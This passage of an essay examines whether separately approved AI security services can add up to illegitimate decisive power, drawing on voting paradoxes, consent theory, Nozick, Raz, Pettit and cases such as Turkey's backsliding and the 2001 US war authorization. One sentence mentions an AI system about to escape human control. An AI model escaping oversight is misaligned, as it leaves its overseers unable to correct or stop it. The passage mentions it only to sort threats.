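| Cara | Narrow | Current | Full | Partial |

All three legislators prefer the agency's current powers to the full system. Yet the agency can propose the narrow system, then the partial one, then the full one, and win every vote with the support of Ada and Cara.

At the first vote, Ada and Cara both know that approving the narrow system will eventually lead to the full one. They also know that if they refuse, the agency will use its two remaining proposals to get the partial system, which both of them like less than the full one. They would both be better off if they could agree to reject everything. But if the current powers were still in place at the last round, the agency would propose the narrow system, and Cara would accept it because it is her favourite. Ada therefore can't rely on Cara to keep the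 agreement, so it fails.

In this example, an agency that had to announce its whole list of proposals at the start could get only the partial system from the same voters. Ali and colleagues prove that with enough rounds and freedom to adapt, the agenda setter always gets her favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is some alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This is often true when the policies involve several issues, or when she can offer projects or money to win votes. She may not have to pay, because being able to make such offers can be enough.

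These legislators could refuse without binding themselves permanently, unlike the court in the model by Howell and colleagues. Ada and Cara approve because they can't control what a different majority would do next.

The result depends on a fixed deadline. Ali and colleagues cite earlier research showing that an agenda setter has much less power if the group can reconsider indefinitely. The result also depends on nobody having a veto. If Ada alone could block any change, the current powers would survive, since she likes them best. The model fits an annual security bill fairly well, because nothing takes effect until the last vote. It fits AI services less well if each starts operating as soon as it wins approval, since the early steps may change what the legislators want or can undo.

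### Would a vote on the package be better?

In the earlier case, where all three governments prefer no services to three, a single vote on the whole package would stop it. But a package vote can also block measures that most voters support. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) gives an example in which seven voters consider nine issues and care equally about each. Seven of the issues have majority support and two have none. Each voter supports only four of the nine, so all seven reject the package. Without the two issues that nobody supports, every voter would support four of the remaining seven and accept the package.

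A majority can also approve a package when it would reject some of the parts separately. In another example from Jones and colleagues, a package of three proposals passes 3–2 even though a majority opposes two of them. A director could use this to pass an unpopular surveillance power by attaching it to a popular defence against hackers. In their simulations, voting on packages is on average slightly better for the group than accepting or rejecting them at random. Jones and colleagues conclude that bad outcomes may be rare when nobody is trying to cause them, but that someone who controls the packages can easily produce them.

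A group can approve every proposal in a package and still prefer to reject the whole package. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, describe five voters and three proposals. Two voters want all three proposals, and each of the others wants a different one. Every proposal passes 3–2. But three of the five voters disagree with most of what has passed, and if they care equally about each proposal, they would vote to replace the whole package with nothing. This is Anscombe's paradox. Carl Wagner showed that it can't occur if the winning sides average at least three quarters of the vote. In the closely related Ostrogorski's paradox, the package that wins issue by issue would lose a vote against some other package, which needn't be its exact opposite.

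A panel that assesses the director's total power can also contradict itself. Suppose three experts consider whether an agency can find any rival's data centre, whether it can shut down any data centre it finds, and whether it can therefore stop any rival.

| | Can it find them? | Can it shut them down? | Can it stop any rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
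| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each expert's are consistent, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. If the panel votes only on the abilities, it finds that the agency has everything it needs to stop any rival, but if it votes only on the conclusion, it finds no such danger. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) treats the paradox of multiple elections as a similar failure, in which every individual respects some constraint but the majority result breaks it. In the three-government example, the constraint is a limit of two services.

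### When no vote on the package takes place

In all these cases, the same people vote on every part, so they could in principle vote on the whole. In the opening example, however, the parliament, the ministry and the allied governments each approved only one service, and no vote or meeting covered all three.

Sequential voting loses much of its value when separate bodies make the decisions. A single body that takes every vote can use the last one to compare the total with and without the last service. With separate bodies, only the last to vote can make that comparison, and it does so according to its own interests. The parliament might be horrified by a shutdown service that can use its monitoring data, but it has no vote on that service, and the allies who do may welcome the combination.

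The bodies may produce a combined result that all of them dislike. Suppose each of three bodies decides whether to approve one service. Each gains 3 from its own service, which protects its networks or industries, but loses 2 from each of the other two. If nobody approves anything, each body gets 0. If all three approve, each gets 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. But each body is better off by 3 if it approves its own service, whatever the others do, so all three approve.

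Showing the bodies the total wouldn't change this, since each can already calculate that it will end up with −1. A body that refused alone would end up with −4, because it would give up its own service and still bear the harm from the other two.

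## Does consent to each step amount to consent to the whole?

A director who faces complaints about the combined system can reply that the people complaining had, between them, approved every service in it, and that by consenting to all the parts they consented to the whole.

Someone can consent to each step without consenting to the whole. Suppose a man's heart doctor offers him nitroglycerin for chest pain, and a month later a clinic offers him sildenafil (Viagra). He accepts both. Each drug would be safe for him on its own, but together they can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. If nobody told him this, he consented to taking each drug but not to the risk of combining them.

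Sometimes consent to the parts is enough. A homeowner who tells a decorator to paint every room white, one room at a time, can't complain that she never agreed to a white interior, since a white interior is just a lot of white rooms. Complementary AI services, such as the four in the earlier example, are more like the two drugs, which together do something that neither does alone.

### What makes consent valid?

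Valid consent depends on what people know, whether they could refuse, what they agreed to, and whether everyone bound by the arrangement took part. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) applies the requirements of knowledge and choice to automated systems that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or bail. It argues that many of these systems fail both requirements, because companies keep the workings secret and a defendant, for example, can't choose a court that doesn't use risk-assessment software.

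A trade ministry is better placed than a defendant, because it can demand documents and reject a chip register. But it can't read the documentation of a shutdown service that nobody has designed yet. The law professor Daniel Solove described a similar problem with personal data in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). Privacy law often relies on asking people to agree to each use of their data. Solove argues that this fails to protect even rational, well-informed people, partly because there are too many requests to consider.

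He calls another difficulty the problem of aggregation. A woman might tell one company a harmless fact and later tell another company a different one. Someone could then combine the two facts with others and work out something she wanted to keep private. She couldn't have weighed that harm when she agreed to either disclosure, because it depended on what other people would later collect and how they would analyse it.

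Reviewers of AI services have fewer requests to consider and more staff to help them, so the number of requests is less of a problem. Aggregation is still a serious problem. Four services can form 11 combinations of two or more, and ten can form 1,013. The reviewer of the first service would have to assess combinations with services that may not exist for years.

Consent also requires a real chance to refuse. A director might say that the allied governments accepted the reshuffle in the opening example because none of them objected. John Locke similarly argued that citizens tacitly consent to a government merely by living in its territory or travelling on its roads. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice about leaving. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto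 a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. Staying aboard doesn't show that the man accepts the captain's authority.

Silence can sometimes be consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons imagines a chairman who tells his board that he is moving the next meeting and asks whether anyone objects. If the members say nothing, their silence counts as consent because they know the chairman will take it as agreement, have time and an easy way to object, and wouldn't suffer badly for objecting. Simmons thinks citizens who simply go on living in a country hardly ever meet these conditions.

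The allied governments may not have consented either. If they learned about the reshuffle from a press release, nobody asked them whether they objected. And if they had already closed their own cyber-defence units, a quarrel with the agency might leave their hospitals unprotected against cyberattacks.

Even informed and voluntary consent covers only what was agreed to. A patient who lets a surgeon take out her appendix hasn't agreed to have a kidney removed. If the parliament approved network monitoring to protect banks and hospitals, an agency that used the data to locate a competitor's computers would be acting without permission, even though it had installed nothing new.

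The parliament could have given wider permission, much as investors let a fund manager choose their shares. But unlike most investments, decisive power can't be taken back. John Stuart Mill thought a person couldn't validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. If Mill was right, even a parliament that understood the combined system perfectly might be unable to consent to it on behalf of future voters.

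Finally, consent binds only those who gave it, or whose representatives gave it for them. A country outside the alliance approved none of the services, so consent can't justify any authority the director has to shut down its data centres.

### Nozick's protection agencies

The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to show that separate private agreements could produce legitimate power even over people who never agreed to anything. To answer anarchists who believed that any state must violate people's rights, he imagined in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how one could arise without doing so.

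1. **Agencies.** At first there is no government. People have rights, and each person may enforce them by punishing wrongdoers and demanding compensation. This is troublesome and dangerous, so people hire protective agencies to do it for them.
2. **Dominance.** Clients of different agencies get into disputes. One agency may win all the fights and attract the loser's clients, or each may control its own territory. If the agencies are evenly matched, they may agree on a common court to avoid constant fighting. In all these cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system.
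3. **Monopoly.** A few people, the independents, still enforce their own rights. The dominant agency forbids them to punish its clients by methods it considers unreliable or unfair. Nozick thinks anyone may resist such methods, but only the dominant agency is strong enough to stop everybody else from using them. He calls the result an *ultraminimal state*, which has a monopoly on force but protects only paying customers.
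4. **Compensation.** The ban leaves some independents unable to defend themselves, so the agency has to compensate them. The cheapest way is usually to protect them against its own clients, free or at a discount. Everyone in the area now has some protection, and the agency has become a *minimal state*.

Protection agencies tend towards monopoly because protection is valuable only relative to other people's strength. Unlike a slightly slower car, which still gets its owner to work, a slightly weaker agency may lose every fight. As its clients leave for the stronger agency, those who remain are in more danger and have more reason to leave.

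The compensation has limits. Suppose the agency's cheapest policy costs 100 a year, and a poor independent used to spend 30 a year enforcing his own rights. The agency may charge him 30 but must cover the other 70. It owes nothing to an independent who can comfortably afford the full price. Nozick compares this to forbidding someone with epilepsy to drive. Those who benefit from the ban should help pay for his taxis, but they can deduct what he would have spent on a car.

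Nozick's story has a lot in common with the separate approval of AI services. People buy protection for ordinary reasons, and nobody who signs up with an agency, he writes, "has in mind anything so grand" as a state. He calls this an invisible-hand explanation because it accounts for a pattern that looks designed without assuming anyone designed it.

Later in the book, Nozick proposes that any distribution of property that arises from a just one by just steps is itself just. He compares this to logic, where valid steps from true premises can lead only to true conclusions. In his most famous example, a million fans each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Nozick asks how this result could be unjust if the fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way.

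A director could apply the same principle to power. If the starting point was fair and every approval was proper, the combined system would be fair too. This is a better argument than the claim that everybody consented to the whole, because it doesn't require anyone to have thought about the whole.

### What did the clients agree to?

Nozick doesn't claim that the clients consented to a state. He sees little point in stretching the idea of a social compact to cover every pattern that results from people's separate choices. Stretched that far, the idea would imply that drivers have a compact about the pattern of traffic on a state's highways on a given day.

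He also distinguishes being entitled to use a power from being entitled to be the one who has it. A restaurant may serve and bill the customers who choose it, but it isn't entitled to be the one they choose. Similarly, a security agency might be entitled to run three services without being entitled to remain the only body that runs them.

In Nozick's account, an agency's rights are just the sum of the rights its clients transferred to it. If one person may do one act and another person may do a second, they may join forces to do anything that consists of only those two acts. But combining rights never creates a new one. No client had a right to shut down a harmless competitor, so no number of clients could give the agency that right.

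The agency's abilities don't add up in the same way. The four services in the earlier example multiplied the director's chance of stopping a rival, whether or not the rival was dangerous. So even if Nozick's argument succeeds completely, a director could gain enormous power to stop rivals without any right to use it against lawful ones.

### Objections to the derivation

Many critics object to the step from dominance to monopoly, where the independents lose the right to use their own methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that this step depends heavily on an unusual view of rights. We normally think that a right to do something means others may not stop us without our permission. Nozick treats some rights as weaker, so that others may override them if they pay suitable compensation.

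If he is right, the agency needs no consent from the independents. But if compensation is enough, the agency could presumably also tax people without asking and give them protection in return. The encyclopedia's article points out that this would be a more direct route to a state. It would also justify the kind of compulsory payment Nozick wanted to avoid.

Nozick has a reason for treating risky methods differently. An independent who decides guilt by reading tea leaves puts innocent people in danger, and it seems wrong to make them wait until he punishes one of them. But the dominant agency judges which methods are too risky and is also the strongest competitor of anyone who uses them. A director who decides which AI projects are too dangerous would have the same conflict of interest.

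Some critics doubt that Nozick's agencies amount to a state. Roy Childs and Eric Mack argued in the 1970s that agencies sharing a court might still compete on prices and services. A federation of AI services could likewise share standards and procedures while leaving command with many directors. The separate steps would then be less threatening, but they also wouldn't produce the monopoly Nozick set out to justify.

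Nozick says little about what would restrain a monopoly if one arose. His minimal state has no elections or legislature, and its customers can't rely on competition to keep the price down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agency might adopt something like a constitution to reassure potential clients, but an agency that already has a monopoly has much less need to reassure them.

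The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that just steps don't always lead to a just result. In one of his examples, a rolling pin accidentally rolls downhill from one person's kitchen into another's, and the second person mistakes it for one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, but the second person now has a rolling pin that belongs to the first.

Nozick's defenders reply that a just step must transfer a right, as an informed and voluntary exchange does, and that it isn't enough for nobody to do wrong. This answers the rolling pin example, but it makes the principle harder for a director to use. If a software update gives a security agency access to another department's data by default, the agency can't claim a right to the data just because nobody misbehaved.

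Another of Cohen's objections applies more directly to power. Chamberlain's fans might think only about the game, but a rich enough player could gain power over people who never bought a ticket. Nozick answers that these people still have everything they had before. That reply is reasonable for money, up to a point, but much weaker for protection, since Nozick himself says that the value of protection depends on how strong other people are. For example, a country can keep all its computers and still become far less secure if a neighbour gains the ability to switch them off.

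Nozick accepts a limit of this kind on property. He says that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. An owner whose water hole is the only one left after the others dried up can't do so either. Nozick also rules out transferring a holding into a larger collection that would leave others worse off than they would have been without private ownership. So even on his view, a sale that would otherwise be fine can be wrong because of what the buyer already owns. Before approving another service, a reviewer applying this limit would have to ask what else the director controlled.

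The actual history also has to be just. In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* published in Mises Daily, the anarchist Murray Rothbard mocked the innocence of Nozick's story and argued that no existing state had arisen that way. Nozick can answer that he only meant to show that a state could arise justly. But a thief doesn't come to own a wallet by proving that the victim could have given it to him, so a director needs to show that his power did arise justly.

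Even a small chance of a defect at each step adds up over a long series. Suppose a director has won 20 approvals, and each has a 5% chance of resting on something seriously improper, such as a misleading application. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 20 are sound is about 36%.

Other philosophers think Nozick gives history too much weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Paul (1979), describes a gang that builds a powerful security force by murder and robbery, then sincerely reforms and uses it only to protect people's rights. It uses this example to suggest that legitimacy depends mainly on how a state behaves now. The same reasoning would count against a director whose approvals were all in order but who now abuses the services.

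### May outsiders stop the process early?

Nozick also thinks that people who foresee a dominant agency may not forbid others to join it. To explain why, he compares two threats between countries. In one, a country has started the countdown on a new weapon that gives it, say, a 5% chance of conquering its neighbour. In the other, a country is growing stronger and has a 5% chance of deciding to attack within ten years. He thinks the neighbour may attack first only in the case of the weapon.

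The probabilities are the same, but the growing country would still have to make a further wrong decision before it did any harm. Nozick suggests that others may not forbid an action merely because it makes such a decision more likely, though they may forbid it if it is a planned step toward the wrong. He recognizes that by the time the wrong comes, those who waited may be too weak to stop it, but he still thinks they may have to let the harmless early stages go ahead.

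On this view, a country outside the alliance would have no right to block the chip register by force, however worried it was about the shutdown service that might follow. A dominant agency would also have no right to stop people from joining a competitor just because the competitor might one day become stronger, so a director who shut down another country's AI project merely to stay ahead would be violating the same principle.

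An AI system about to escape human control would be much closer to the weapon with the countdown, because it could do enormous harm without any further decision by its developers. Nozick's distinction gives less guidance about the many projects that would fall in between, such as a system that is safe until somebody removes its safeguards.

Nozick also sees that voluntary steps could leave everyone worse off. In one example, two people can each either join an agency and try to keep the other from joining a rival one, or stay out. If both stay out, each gets 7. If both join, each gets 5. If only one joins, that person gets 10 and the other gets 0. Each does better by joining, whatever the other does, so both join and get 5. Nozick remarks that the state would then be the unfortunate result of such a situation, though some people present it as the way to escape one.

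This resembles the three bodies that each approved a service and ended up with −1. Saying they consented to the result is misleading, because none of them could choose the outcome in which all three refused.

### Tests other than consent

If consent can't justify the combined system, another standard of legitimacy might. In *Facing Authority*, Fossen (2024) notes that philosophers have proposed many such standards, including order, human rights and collective self-government, and still disagree deeply. He argues that judging a regime also involves deciding what it is, for example a parliamentary democracy or a police state. People could similarly disagree about whether a combined system is a safety network with an emergency switch or a police force that can reach into every computer.

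Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate for someone if she would better act on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directions than by deciding for herself. A hospital administrator who knows little about hacking may have good reason to follow a security agency's instructions about software updates, even if she never agreed to obey it.

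This kind of authority is limited to particular people and subjects. The agency might have authority over the administrator on network security but none over a chip company, whose engineers know more than the agency does. An agency that deserves obedience on three subjects doesn't automatically deserve it on a fourth, even if its three services together give it the power to compel obedience there. So Raz's view could support many of the services individually without supporting decisive power.

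Stone and Mittelstadt reject theories that base legitimacy on good results. In their example, a skilled investor would manage her wasteful friend's finances better than the friend does, but that doesn't entitle her to take them over. Raz can partly accommodate this objection, because he later added that some matters are more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Those matters very likely include choosing who should hold permanent power over everybody, but probably not preventing a global catastrophe.

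Another approach bases legitimacy on fair procedure. People in a democracy never agree about everything, but they can have equal influence over decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic that this can make automated systems legitimate. Under this approach, a parliament could authorize a monitoring service over a minority's objections, which a strict requirement of consent would not allow.

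They add that a new relationship of power needs new authorization, whether the change is in who holds the power or what the holder can do. Their example is COMPAS, software that helps judges decide whether to detain defendants before trial. The courts already had the authority to make these decisions, but the software gave its developer, Northpointe, influence that had previously belonged to the state. The reshuffle in the opening example is a clearer case. A new body took over the services and could do things with them that no previous director could, so the old approvals wouldn't cover the new arrangement.

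Regular elections might renew the authorization. Voters who never considered the combined system can still elect a government that promises to break it up. Elections give people repeated chances to change course, although, for reasons the voting paradoxes illustrate, an election isn't a vote on the combined system alone. Those chances depend on a losing director handing over control, and nobody could force a director with decisive power to do so.

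John Rawls proposed a further test for the most basic political arrangements. The essentials of a constitution should be ones that no reasonable person would reject, and citizens should defend them with reasons they can all share. He didn't think most ordinary policies had to meet this test. A chip register and a service that blocks hackers both look like ordinary policies. But a combined system that could override every other institution would surely be part of the basic structure of society. The services could therefore each be approved without meeting Rawls's test, even though the system they form ought to meet it.

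Philip Pettit's theory of freedom raises a different worry. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree if someone can interfere in their lives as he pleases, even if he never does. Pettit calls this *domination*. His standard example is a slave whose master happens to be kind. The slave may do whatever he likes, but only because the master lets him. Pettit doesn't object to power that the people subject to it can control, so laws in a good democracy need not make citizens unfree.

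On this view, the combined system could wrong people before the director misused it. The wrong would begin when the director gained uncontrolled power over them, perhaps through the reshuffle or a routine upgrade. A reviewer who checked each service only for evidence of abuse would miss that wrong.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that interference reduces freedom very little if it is very unlikely. People can still make plans and carry them out if a director will almost certainly leave them alone. This seems a fair point about some kindly masters, but it is less reassuring when nobody can remove a director's successors, who may have different plans.

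Someone concerned about domination could still favour stabilization, because without any defences people might be at the mercy of whoever first built a dangerous AI system. Someone who accepts Pettit's theory could therefore support strong services as long as the people subject to them controlled their use. Rival directors who only checked each other wouldn't meet that condition.

### People who approved no step

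The theories give different answers for foreign populations. A consent theorist would say the director has no authority over people in a country that approved nothing. If their government signed a treaty, the answer depends on whether it could consent on their behalf. A dictator's signature is weak evidence of his subjects' consent, and even an elected government might have signed to avoid losing access to chips.

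Nozick's theory treats them like the independents. Without their consent, a director could forbid them to run dangerous AI systems, but it might have to compensate anyone the ban disadvantaged. The cheapest compensation would probably be free protection. That would be fairer than a ban without compensation, but it could also increase the director's power, as it did when the ally in the earlier example closed its own cyber-defence unit.

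Raz's view is more favourable to the director. A service that helped foreigners avoid a catastrophe could have some authority over them without their consent, but only on matters where following it helped them act on their own reasons. A theory based on democratic procedure would support the director less, because foreigners can't vote in the director's elections. Pettit's theory implies that even if those elections were good, foreigners could be dominated by another country's voters.

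But a director need not always wait for permission. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that apartheid South Africa was plainly illegitimate, yet it could still be right for its police to enforce the law against murder. Similarly, a director might be justified in shutting down a foreign data centre if an AI system there was about to kill many people. The people in that country could still demand that the director give up the power to do it again.

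## What happened when political power grew by authorized steps?

The closest evidence about how a combined system of AI services might turn out comes from politics, because no government has yet run such a system for decades. Some elected leaders have removed the limits on their own power by lawful means. American presidents have used one war authorization to fight groups that didn't exist when Congress passed it. European states have given a shared union more powers, treaty by treaty, and one of them has left.

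### Leaders who dismantle the checks on them

In *executive aggrandizement*, a term from Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), an elected leader weakens the checks on his power one at a time. Each change either passes some kind of vote or comes by decree from a freely elected official, so the leader can claim a democratic mandate for it, unlike a general who seizes power by force.

Turkey is one of Bermeo's main examples. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election and increased its vote share in 2007 and 2011. The event in the last row of the table happened after her article was published.

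| Year | What changed | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Prosecutors could charge journalists for discussing subjects the authorities considered controversial | Parliament |
| Later years | Officials could block websites more easily and forbid broadcasters to cover certain issues | Parliament |
| 2010 | The president could name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court | Voters, in a referendum |
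| 2014 | The justice minister could appoint members of the council that manages judges, and controlled the inspectors who discipline them | Parliament |
| 2014 | The intelligence agency could collect data from any organization without a judge's permission | Parliament |
| 2017 | The president took over the prime minister's powers | Voters, in a referendum |

There were decent arguments for some of these steps. The army had forced out four governments since 1960, and in 2008 the Constitutional Court came within one vote of banning Erdoğan's party. Reducing the power of generals and judges could seem to make Turkey more democratic, and Bermeo notes that even critics saw some merit in this argument. The 2010 referendum combined about two dozen constitutional changes in a single yes-or-no question, including one that ended the legal immunity of the generals behind the 1980 coup. The package won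 58% of the vote, but that is weak evidence of how many people wanted the president to choose the judges.

The early steps also changed who would review the later ones. In 2014 the Constitutional Court struck down parts of the law on judges within two months, but officials the government had already dismissed under it didn't get their jobs back. Bermeo reports that more than 3,000 sitting judges lost their posts within six months. When voters approved the new presidency in 2017, with 51% of the vote, the country was under a state of emergency and dozens of journalists were in prison.

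Turkey still holds contested elections, but too few other freedoms remain for political scientists to class it as a democracy. Nobody has reversed the main changes. But Erdoğan is far from having decisive power. His opponents won Istanbul in 2019 and got more votes than his party in the 2024 local elections.

Bermeo thinks gradual change weakens resistance partly because the subjects are dull. Few people will march over the rules for drawing electoral districts, and a leader can dismiss the judges and journalists who do object as special interests. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard 2021) draws on sixteen cases and similarly argues that small abuses divide and disorient the opposition, but it also blames polarization and the ruler's control of the legislature. Bermeo also says that aggrandizement happens where a majority already supports the leader. Erdoğan might have won a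 vote on most of the listed changes at once, in which case the small steps mattered less than they seem to have.

Ecuador began in much the same way but ended differently. In 2007, 82% of voters backed President Rafael Correa's plan for an assembly to write a new constitution, and 64% approved the result in 2008. The assembly suspended Congress and took over its work. By 2013 Correa's party held 73% of the seats in the legislature, which abolished presidential term limits in December 2015. But by then his party had lost local elections, crowds were protesting, and he had announced that he wouldn't run in 2017. His successor, from the same party, held a referendum in 2018, and voters restored the limits.

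### How often does it end in autocracy?

The largest collection of data on such cases comes from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate political institutions. Its researchers combine the ratings into an index of electoral democracy from 0 to 1. They record an episode of *autocratization* when a decline in a country's score begins with a drop of at least 0.01 in a year and eventually totals at least 0.1.

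| Episodes that began in a democracy | Total | Became an autocracy | Stopped before that | Outcome still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds, 1900–2019 | 96 | 65 | 19 | 12 |
| Gradual erosion by legally elected leaders, 1994–2017 | 33 | 18 | 5 | 10 |
| Episodes under way in 2025 | 28 | 15 | – | 13 |

The top row comes from *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) and includes coups as well as lawful erosion. Of the 84 episodes that had finished, 77% ended in autocracy. The second row, from an earlier V-Dem count, is closer to the subject here. In that count, 18 of 23 finished episodes (78%) ended in autocracy. Gradual erosion therefore seems to end in autocracy about as often as autocratization in general, though 23 cases aren't many.

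*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which has the newest figures, counts 44 countries as autocratizing in 2025. Of these, 28 started as democracies, and 15 of those 28 (54%) are no longer democracies. This isn't a final failure rate, because eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only this year or last, and their episodes may continue for a long time. Countries also leave the list when an episode ends, either because an election reversed it, as in Mauritius in 2024, or because autocracy became stable, as in Turkey.

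These percentages describe what happens after a serious decline has begun, which is rare. Boese and colleagues found that a decline began in 96 of the 4,374 years in which a democracy could have entered one. That averages about one start per 46 years of democracy, although starts have become much more common since 1993.

The threshold of 0.1 also excludes attempts that were stopped early. Suppose 100 elected leaders begin removing checks on their power. Courts or voters stop 50 of them before the score has fallen by 0.1, and 40 of the other 50 establish autocracies. The data would include only those other 50 attempts and show that 80% led to autocracy, when the rate for all 100 was 40%. Nobody knows how many attempts have been stopped early, so we can't correct the published figures for them.

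Countries that lose democracy often regain it. According to the V-Dem Institute, 46% of the episodes of democratic decline that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 led to a breakdown that was later reversed, usually quite quickly. Stopping the decline before democracy breaks down is less common. Boese and colleagues put the share at 23% of finished episodes, and Capacity4dev's *U-turns* gives 11% for the period to 2023. But nearly 90% of the countries that have gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994 failed to keep the restored level of democracy for five years.

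Boese and colleagues also find that strong judicial limits on the executive are associated with a lower risk of starting an episode and a better chance of stopping one. Wealth is associated only with the lower risk of starting. Courts may protect these countries, or leaders who can't dominate a country may also be unable to dominate its courts. Democracy scores also involve a lot of judgement. Our World in Data (2022) compares the leading measures of democracy and concludes that the recent decline is substantial but uncertain and limited.

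Political power can grow quickly through authorized steps. Hungary's score for liberal democracy, which also counts checks on the executive, fell by 0.45 between 2009 and 2025. Nord and colleagues report that the American score fell by 0.22 between 2023 and 2025, mostly in the last year. They find that the largest losses were in Congress's ability to restrain the president and that elections remained largely unaffected.

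### One authorization, many wars

Congress had been losing control over the use of force for much longer. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorized the president to use force against anyone he determined had planned, committed or aided the attacks, or had harboured those responsible. The vote was 98–0 in the Senate and 420–1 in the House. Congress had refused a White House draft that would also have allowed force to pre-empt future terrorism in general, but the version it passed named no group or country and had no end date.

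The president's lawyers then extended the authorization. In 2004 a Pentagon order on prisoners included "associated forces" of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, a phrase that isn't in the authorization. The idea came from the older law of war, in which a country that joins its ally's war becomes an enemy too. Federal courts accepted the phrase in cases about prisoners, and Congress used it in a 2011 detention law. In 2014 the Obama administration applied the authorization to Islamic State, al-Qaeda's former branch in Iraq, which al-Qaeda had publicly disowned months earlier. In 2016 it added al-Shabaab in Somalia, which had emerged several years after the attacks.

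In 2015, Obama asked Congress for a separate three-year authorization to fight Islamic State, though he insisted he didn't need one. Congress never voted on it but kept funding the war. An army captain, Nathan Smith, asked a court to decide whether the war was legal, and the judge dismissed the case without deciding. By 2021, according to Stephanie Savell of Brown University's Costs of War project, presidents had cited the 2001 authorization for counterterrorism operations in 22 countries.

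Members of Congress have repeatedly tried to repeal the 2001 authorization. In 2017 a House committee adopted a repeal amendment from Barbara Lee, who had cast the only vote against the authorization, but party leaders removed it from the bill. The Senate set aside another proposal that year by 61 votes to 36, and rejected one in 2023 by 86 to 9. The 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war against Iraq were easier to repeal because they were hardly being used. A defence law of December 2025 repealed both but left the 2001 authorization in force.

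The voting rules also favour the president. A simple majority in each house can authorize a war, but the president can veto a repeal, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. When Congress voted in 2019 to end American involvement in the war in Yemen, President Trump vetoed the resolution. Senators then voted 53 to 45 in favour of overriding him, short of the two thirds required.

A Congressional Research Service report gives another reason why Congress doesn't defend its powers better. Members of Congress reasonably put the policy results they want now ahead of the institution's long-term power. For example, a member who wanted to bomb Islamic State in 2014 could get that without voting for it. Members of a large body may also feel that protecting the institution isn't their job.

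Repeal might change less than its supporters hope, because presidents also claim constitutional power to use some force without Congress's approval, as Obama did in Libya in 2011. The authorization makes it easier to fight a long war lawfully, but we can't attribute every war since 2001 to it.

### When silence counts as approval

Much of the 2001 authorization's reach depends on extensions that Congress knew about and didn't stop. The best-known account of how such silence can create power is in the Supreme Court's 1952 decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from interrupting the supply of weapons. The Court ruled against him, 6–3.

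Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the result but argued in a separate opinion that what presidents do can affect what the Constitution allows them to do. If presidents have used a power systematically and without a break, and Congress has long known about it and never questioned it, a court may treat the practice as a "gloss" on the executive power in the Constitution's text.

He then checked whether such a practice supported Truman. In an earlier case, the Court had upheld the president's power to withdraw public land from private sale, after presidents had done so at least 252 times in 80 years. Frankfurter found three factory seizures in comparable circumstances, all from the second half of 1941. He added that Congress had considered giving presidents a general seizure power in 1947 and decided against it. He warned that dangerous power "does not come in a day" but grows slowly when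 nobody enforces the limits, even if the people who overstep them mean well.

On this view, a reviewer who lets a doubtful use pass also provides evidence for the next one. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court relied on Frankfurter's gloss when it upheld a settlement with Iran that cancelled American companies' lawsuits. Presidents had settled claims against foreign governments for almost two centuries, and Congress had accepted the practice.

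The same test gives reviewers a fairly easy way to protect themselves. It requires that Congress knew about the practice and never questioned it, so a formal objection can weaken the precedent even if it doesn't stop the action. In the formal model of a court and a president, the court had to either grant a power permanently or refuse it forever. A reviewer has a third option, which is to say "we are allowing this once, and don't accept that you were entitled to it." It is less clear how much such an objection would help after the twentieth repetition.

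### Powers handed over by treaty

The European Union is a test of whether power can grow by steps and stay legitimate, because its members approved the main steps openly and can leave. Six countries founded its predecessor in 1957 to run a common market. Later treaties added environmental policy, a single currency, and cooperation on borders, policing and foreign policy. Every member had to ratify each treaty, through its parliament or a referendum.

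National parliaments and voters sometimes refused a step. The French National Assembly blocked a joint European army in 1954, and the EU still doesn't have one. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, then accepted it a year later with exemptions from the single currency and defence policy. French and Dutch voters turned down a European constitution in 2005. Governments then put most of its contents into the Lisbon Treaty, which France and the Netherlands ratified without another referendum. When Irish voters rejected Lisbon in 2008, they got some assurances and a second referendum.

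The EU has also gained power without new treaties. Lawyers call its powers competences, and use the term *competence creep* for its growing influence over subjects that the members never clearly handed over. In the 1970s, for example, the governments passed European laws on pollution although the treaty didn't mention the environment. They used a clause that let them act by unanimous vote if the common market's aims required it and the treaty provided no specific power. A treaty that took effect in 1987 then explicitly added environmental policy. Critics object that ministers had made law in Brussels on subjects their parliaments had never transferred. Others reply that every government agreed at the time and every parliament later accepted the result.

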